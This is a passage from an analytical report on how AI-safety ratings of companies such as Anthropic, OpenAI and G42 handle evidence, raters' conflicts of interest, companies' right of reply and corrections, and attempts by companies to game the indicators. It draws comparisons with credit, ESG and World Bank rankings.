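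Some of the evidence already in the index fits Robinson's complaint. OpenAI's leaders can override its internal safety advisory group, and outside tests finished only after broad internal use. Reviewers discussing the company's whistleblowing record also noted the alleged firing of an employee, Ryan Beiermeister. This evidence makes the complaint more plausible, but OpenAI's C for governance already reflects part of the problem.

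In November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, 2026). The report supports the general worry but is weaker evidence about culture, and a rater can't tell whether the unnamed employees are repeating what colleagues told them.

Someone who resigns from an AI company may have a grievance or want attention, but may also have given up a well-paid job to speak freely. People who stay have an interest in defending the company. A doubtful motive is a good reason to check a claim more carefully, but not to ignore a document that supports it.

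Raters also shouldn't compare companies by counting their public critics. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns, while Meta has enforced such an agreement. Former Anthropic employees may be freer to complain, and lowering Anthropic's score for each complaint would penalize the company for letting them speak.

Based on these accounts alone, a rater could leave both companies' scores unchanged and mark OpenAI's reporting culture as under review. The rater would then ask Robinson and OpenAI the same specific questions, such as whether anyone had changed a safety report against its writers' advice.

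### Whether bad news should count for more

Bad news often deserves more weight than good news because a rater learns more from a company's admission than from its boast. Rating a company too high can also do more harm than rating it too low, since a regulator may overlook a dangerous company, while a careful company with a low rating mostly suffers unfair embarrassment. When a company drops one important promise, people also have some reason to doubt its others.

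A rater who already discounts favourable company claims would count the difference in sources twice by adding an extra penalty for bad news. Suppose ten pieces of good news and ten equally strong pieces of bad news come out about a company whose conduct hasn't changed. If each good item added one point and each bad item took away two, its score would fall by ten points.

An extra penalty would also discourage disclosure. Anthropic might have withheld the 39% figure for Mythos 5 if it had expected that figure to lower its score by twice as much as fixing the problem would later raise it.

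It seems better to weigh each piece of evidence, favorable or unfavorable, by how strongly it separates careful companies from careless ones. Bad news will still often move scores more, but only when it is stronger evidence. A user who is especially worried about overrating a company can require a higher score before trusting it.

Raters should also respond to good news as quickly as they respond to bad news. If a rater flags bad news at once but waits months to verify good news, scores will be too low in the meantime. Credit rating agencies avoid this by saying whether a review could lead to an upgrade or a downgrade. After the Mythos 5.2 result, an AI rater could have marked Anthropic as "under review for a possible increase" until an outsider had repeated the test.

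## The rater's independence and the companies' reaction to being rated

The people who rate AI companies have employers, funders and opinions of their own, and they often know the people they rate because the field is so small. The companies read the ratings and can respond by improving their safety or just their score.

### Conflicts that the raters disclose

SaferAI helped write G42's safety framework, then ranked it third with a score of 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in two footnotes, but they don't say how much SaferAI contributed or whether the same people advised G42 and scored it.

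Even if everyone acts in good faith, a company that takes SaferAI's advice will naturally write the kind of document that scores well, because SaferAI scores companies on a risk management approach that its own researchers developed. G42 has 38% for risk governance, second only to Anthropic. SaferAI could have asked an outsider to score G42, and it could print the footnote in the ranking table, where more people would see it.

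Kevin Klyman, who co-wrote the Transparency Index, took a job at Google in October 2025, two months before the results came out. Wan and colleagues say that the scores were final by then, that Klyman left the project and that a colleague reviewed his contributions. But people usually discuss a job before they start it, and companies were still replying to their draft scores in September. The better protection is that two people scored every indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and discussed the rest, so one person could not easily have raised Google's score. Google finished with 41, almost exactly the average.

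If an analyst joins a company that he or she helped to rate, European rules require the credit rating agency to review the analyst's relevant work from the previous two years.

Rishi Bommasani, who leads the Transparency Index, also helped write the EU's Code of Practice. Companies that signed the code score 11.2 points higher on the index, on average, than those that didn't, but Wan and colleagues note that the code appeared too late to have influenced the scores.

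### Funding and the choice of reviewers

Borrowers pay the big credit rating agencies to rate them, which gives the agencies a reason to be generous. The AI Safety Index doesn't have this problem. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, accepts no money from governments, large technology companies or companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, according to the institute's *Finances*. The institute's largest donor by far is the programmer Vitalik Buterin, who has no role in its decisions. Elon Musk provided early funding, but this has not visibly helped his company xAI, which got an F.

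The institute has a more awkward connection to Anthropic through Jaan Tallinn, who sits on the institute's board and has donated to it. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The institute's account of its finances mentions the donations and a conflict-of-interest policy that covers every director, but it doesn't mention the investment. Outside reviewers give the grades, and nothing suggests that Tallinn influenced them. Still, Anthropic ranks first in the index, so the investment should be reported alongside the ranking.

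The Future of Life Institute also campaigns, and in March 2023 it circulated a letter calling for a six-month pause in training powerful AI. Axios notes that several of the index's reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. The institute nevertheless calls the index "impartial".

Strong views are different from a financial interest, and experts on catastrophic risk who have no opinion about it would be hard to find. A worried panel will probably grade every company more strictly, which lowers the grades more than it changes the ranking. The institute could test this by adding two or three qualified reviewers who think the danger is remote and publishing the ranking with and without their scores.

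The Future of Life Institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest", but doesn't explain what it counts as a conflict. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored California's SB 53. The index has an indicator for how companies engage with AI safety legislation. Revanur knows the subject well, but a company that opposed SB 53 could reasonably object to her grading its engagement with legislation. Readers can't tell whether she did, because the institute doesn't publish who graded which dimension.

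The institute could keep individual grades confidential and still publish each reviewer's interests and the dimensions they graded. Reviewers with a close connection to a company could abstain from grading that company.

### Two indicators that favour the rater

Two of the ten information-sharing indicators concern the institute itself. One is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The other is whether the company has endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

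The institute organised that statement, as Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) and Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) reported. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the index reviewer Stuart Russell among the signatories. The index's grading sheet describes the statement as an open letter backed by a broad coalition, without naming the organiser.

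The survey indicator rewards companies for cooperating with this particular rater. The case for it is that the answers are public and reveal things that companies publish nowhere else, but companies already get credit for those answers under other indicators, such as whistleblowing. The indicator also weakens the evidence that the index has influence. Tegmark cites the growing number of answers as a sign that companies care, and *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) called participation "a win for transparency", but a company may answer simply because silence lowers its grade. Printing "answered" or "did not answer" beside the grade would give readers the same information as the indicator.

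The results don't support treating the endorsement as a measure of safety. The argument for counting it is that a public promise of restraint matters, especially from a company's leaders. But of the nine companies' chief executives, only Z.ai's has signed, and Z.ai has no safety framework and got an F for existential safety. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have signed, but none of their leaders have.

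A company can also decline to sign in good faith, because it thinks a ban would be impossible to enforce or prefers a different agreement. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all said they could support a pause if competitors also stopped under rules everyone could verify. Those offers are vague and heavily conditional, but they are at least as relevant as a signature.

The two indicators carry enough weight to change published results. If reviewers weight the ten indicators equally, full credit on one of them adds 4 ÷ 60, or about 0.07 points, to the overall score. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI had no credit for this indicator, and their leaders then signed the statement. Without any change to the companies' models, Anthropic's score would rise from 2.66 to 2.73 and its grade from C+ to B-, while OpenAI's score would rise from 2.28 to 2.35 and its grade from C to C+.

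Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud by 0.01 points. Z.ai did well on both indicators and Alibaba did well on neither. That difference could be worth up to 0.13 points, so fifth place may have depended on these two indicators.

It would be better to drop the endorsement and ask whether the company has publicly stated conditions under which it would stop development, whoever proposed them. The institute could still list the signatories elsewhere.

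### How the World Bank lost its ranking

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company, and governments cared a great deal about it. The bank suspended the report in 2020 after finding irregularities in the data and ended it in September 2021.

The law firm WilmerHale's report for the World Bank, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (2021), found that China was due to fall to 85th place in the 2018 edition. The bank's leaders were negotiating an increase in its capital at the time, and China's support mattered. Under pressure from senior officials, staff looked for changes that would raise China's score, and the published edition ranked China 78th, the same as the year before. Kristalina Georgieva, then the bank's chief executive, disputed the report's account of her role. The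 investigators also found improper changes to Saudi Arabia's data in the 2020 edition.

The bank was also selling governments advice on improving their business rules. A panel of outside economists that reviewed the ranking in 2021 said the bank should not score countries while accepting payment to coach them on their scores. SaferAI's work for G42 raises the same question on a much smaller scale.

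*Doing Business* had a published method and detailed data, but control over the numbers failed after senior people had seen the draft ranking. An AI rater faces the same danger if someone who raises its money, or who hopes to work with a company on policy, can ask for "another look" at one score. The scorers should save a locked copy of the draft scores and record every later change, with the reason and the name of whoever asked for it.

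### Right of reply and corrections

Companies should be able to correct mistakes before a rating comes out. Their replies to the 2025 Transparency Index raised scores by 9.7 points on average, and AI21 Labs gained 19. Wan and colleagues also sent companies the finished reports for a last check and shared the release materials with them a few days before publication.

The AI Safety Index's published method describes a survey but no step in which companies check the evidence or their draft grades. Such a step might have caught the survey answers that appear under Alibaba Cloud's name but probably belong to Z.ai.

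A right of reply also gives companies a chance to lobby, and large companies have more staff for it. To limit this, a rater can:

- send each company the evidence about it, without the grades or the ranking;
- give every company the same deadline;
- accept corrections of fact, and print disagreements about judgement instead of negotiating over them;
- publish the score before and after the reply.

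The last step would have been useful for the Transparency Index. A 19-point gain could mean that the team had overlooked a lot or that AI21 Labs published a lot at the last minute, and the two explanations support different conclusions about the company.

Mistakes will remain after publication. The Future of Life Institute invites corrections by email, but its page for the summer edition has no list of corrections. The report refers to "eight companies" and then names nine, while the web page says nine. That error is harmless, but a reader who sees that the report gives OpenAI both a C and a C+ needs to know which is right. For each correction, a log needs only the date, the old text, the new text and whether any score changed. It should also list corrections the rater rejected and briefly say why.

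### Rules that already bind other raters

The European Union has regulated agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance matters since 2 July 2026, under Regulation 2024/3005. Agencies already in business had four months to apply for authorisation. The European Securities and Markets Authority supervises them and can fine them up to 10% of their annual turnover.

Several of the duties would suit AI ratings:

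| Duty under the EU regulation | What it would mean for an AI rater |
|---|---|
| Don't sell consulting alongside ratings | Don't help write a framework and then score it |
| Publish methods, data sources and, for combined scores, the weights | Ask reviewers to state how they weighted the indicators |
| Give a company at least two working days before its first rating, so it can point out factual errors | Send the evidence to every company before publication |
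| Identify, manage and disclose conflicts of interest | Publish the interests of staff, funders and reviewers |
| Handle complaints through a set procedure | Name someone other than the original scorer to decide disputes |

The regulation probably doesn't apply to the existing AI raters, because it exempts ratings that nonprofits publish for non-commercial purposes. A firm that sold ratings of AI companies' governance to investors might well fall under it.

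Complying with full regulation would be a heavy burden for a small nonprofit and impossible for someone like Stein-Perlman, who rated companies alone. Regulation could also let companies silence critics with complaints. But most of the duties in the table are easy to adopt voluntarily. Two working days is too short for AI companies, which need to check dozens of claims. The Transparency Index's one-week period is more realistic.

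### How companies answer their grades

Companies' public replies have been brief, and in the three quoted or described here, no company disputed a particular finding. After the December 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index, Google DeepMind told reporters it would "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). xAI sent an apparently automatic reply, "Legacy media lies". According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI said that it shares its safety frameworks, evaluations and research and keeps strengthening its protections.

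Mistral, which came last in the summer edition, told Axios that the index penalises open models like its own, because businesses that download them decide how to adapt them and can add the safety controls they need. It also warned against letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone.

Mistral's objection is fair for some indicators. One of them covers preventing people from removing a model's safeguards, which a developer can't easily do when people run the model on their own computers. But Mistral can release open weights and still publish a whistleblowing policy and the safety framework it promised in Seoul. Testing before release arguably matters more for an open model, because the developer can't withdraw it afterwards. The index could include a second score that leaves out the few indicators that depend on controlling access. If Mistral still came last, its open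 weights would explain little of its grade.

### Evidence that ratings change behaviour

*How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), by Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel, is one of the better studies of how companies react to ratings. They studied several hundred American companies and the environmental ratings of KLD, an agency that advised socially minded investors. KLD had greatly expanded the number of companies it rated, so the researchers could compare newly rated companies with others before and after the change. They measured the companies' toxic emissions using reports to the US government, which are separate from the ratings.

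Companies that got a poor rating later cut their emissions more than companies that got a better rating or none. The response was stronger among companies that could improve cheaply and among those in highly regulated industries, where a company had more to gain from a good environmental record.

The study is useful because it measures emissions separately from the KLD ratings. From later ratings alone, it could not have shown whether factories had become cleaner or companies had only improved their paperwork. Plants report their own emissions, so the measure isn't perfect, but AI safety has nothing comparable yet.

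The Transparency Index provides the clearest evidence that AI companies respond to being rated. In 2024, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. These disclosures accounted for roughly half of the points earned by AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer. Some companies also set up internal procedures for preparing their reports. At the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had made security promises to the White House had published nothing about how they protect their model weights. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed enough about this, and Wan and colleagues attribute some of those disclosures to the index itself.

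Companies that disclose more because someone asks can easily stop when they lose interest, and not all of the gains lasted. Only half as many companies wrote reports in 2025, and some stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. The average score also fell, but an unknown part of that drop comes from newly added companies and changed indicators. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second-to-last in 2025.

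Wan and colleagues also noticed that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. They suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, a rating mainly puts pressure on companies near the bottom, though xAI and Midjourney, which scored 14 out of 100, seem not to mind.

The main evidence against ratings having a strong effect is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened their pause commitments while the Future of Life Institute was grading them. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose after it weakened its commitments. The companies might have retreated further without the index, but nobody can observe that. Chatterji and Toffel's result suggests that companies respond to ratings when improvement is cheap. Publishing a whistleblowing policy costs little, while pausing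 a leading model could cost billions and let competitors get ahead.

Ratings can also affect companies by influencing legislation. According to Wan and colleagues, the first Transparency Index in 2023 influenced the EU AI Act's transparency requirements and a bill in the US Congress. This effect may last longer than the embarrassment of a bad grade, since a company can ignore a grade more easily than a law.

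### Raising a score without becoming safer

Companies can use any published list of indicators to decide what to improve and what to fake. In 2012 Vladimir Putin ordered the Russian government to raise the country from 120th place in the *Doing Business* ranking to 20th by 2018. Russia had reached 28th by the 2020 edition. Some procedures did get faster, but the ranking covered only Moscow and St Petersburg in Russia, and it measured formal rules better than the risk that officials would seize a business.

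AI companies have similar opportunities. Because SaferAI publishes its scores for every indicator, a company with the median score of 18% could raise it to about 51% by copying its competitors' best wording, without changing anything its engineers do. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. California's fines for breaking a published framework should discourage this.

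Other shortcuts are less obvious. The index's safety benchmarks are public, so a company can train its model on similar questions and improve the model's results much more than its behaviour with real users. The company can also hire an outside tester it expects to be lenient, or assign more people to answering raters' questions.

Self-reported answers are easy to inflate when nobody can check them. Columbia University was second in the *U.S. News* college ranking in 2022 when Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor there, compared its reported class sizes and other figures with public records. The university later admitted errors and fell to 18th in the next ranking. Thaddeus could check the class sizes because Columbia's course directory was public, but outsiders have no similar record for checking a company's claim that it tested a model for five weeks.

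Indicators are harder to game when a good score requires something costly, or when someone outside the company controls the evidence:

| Indicator | Cheap way to score well | Version that is harder to game |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Copy competitors' best wording | An outsider checks which of last year's promises the company kept |
| Safety benchmarks | Train on the published questions | Testers use unpublished questions on the version that customers get |
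| Outside testing | Hire a lenient tester for a few days | The tester has long access, discloses its fee and can publish without permission |
| Whistleblowing | Publish a good policy | The company reports how many complaints it received and what happened, and staff answer an anonymous survey |
| Power to stop a release | Name a committee | The company documents a release that the committee delayed or changed |

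These versions have weaknesses too. A company could delay a minor release for show, and a low number of complaints could mean either few problems or staff who are afraid to complain. They also take more work, so a small rater might use them for only five or six important indicators.

A rater can also compare changes in a company's score for written policies with changes in its results on unpublished tests. If the policy score rises by 20 points and the test results don't move, the rater should report both but not count the policy gain as evidence that the company has become safer. The new policies may still be worth having, because employees can cite them when a manager wants to skip a test.
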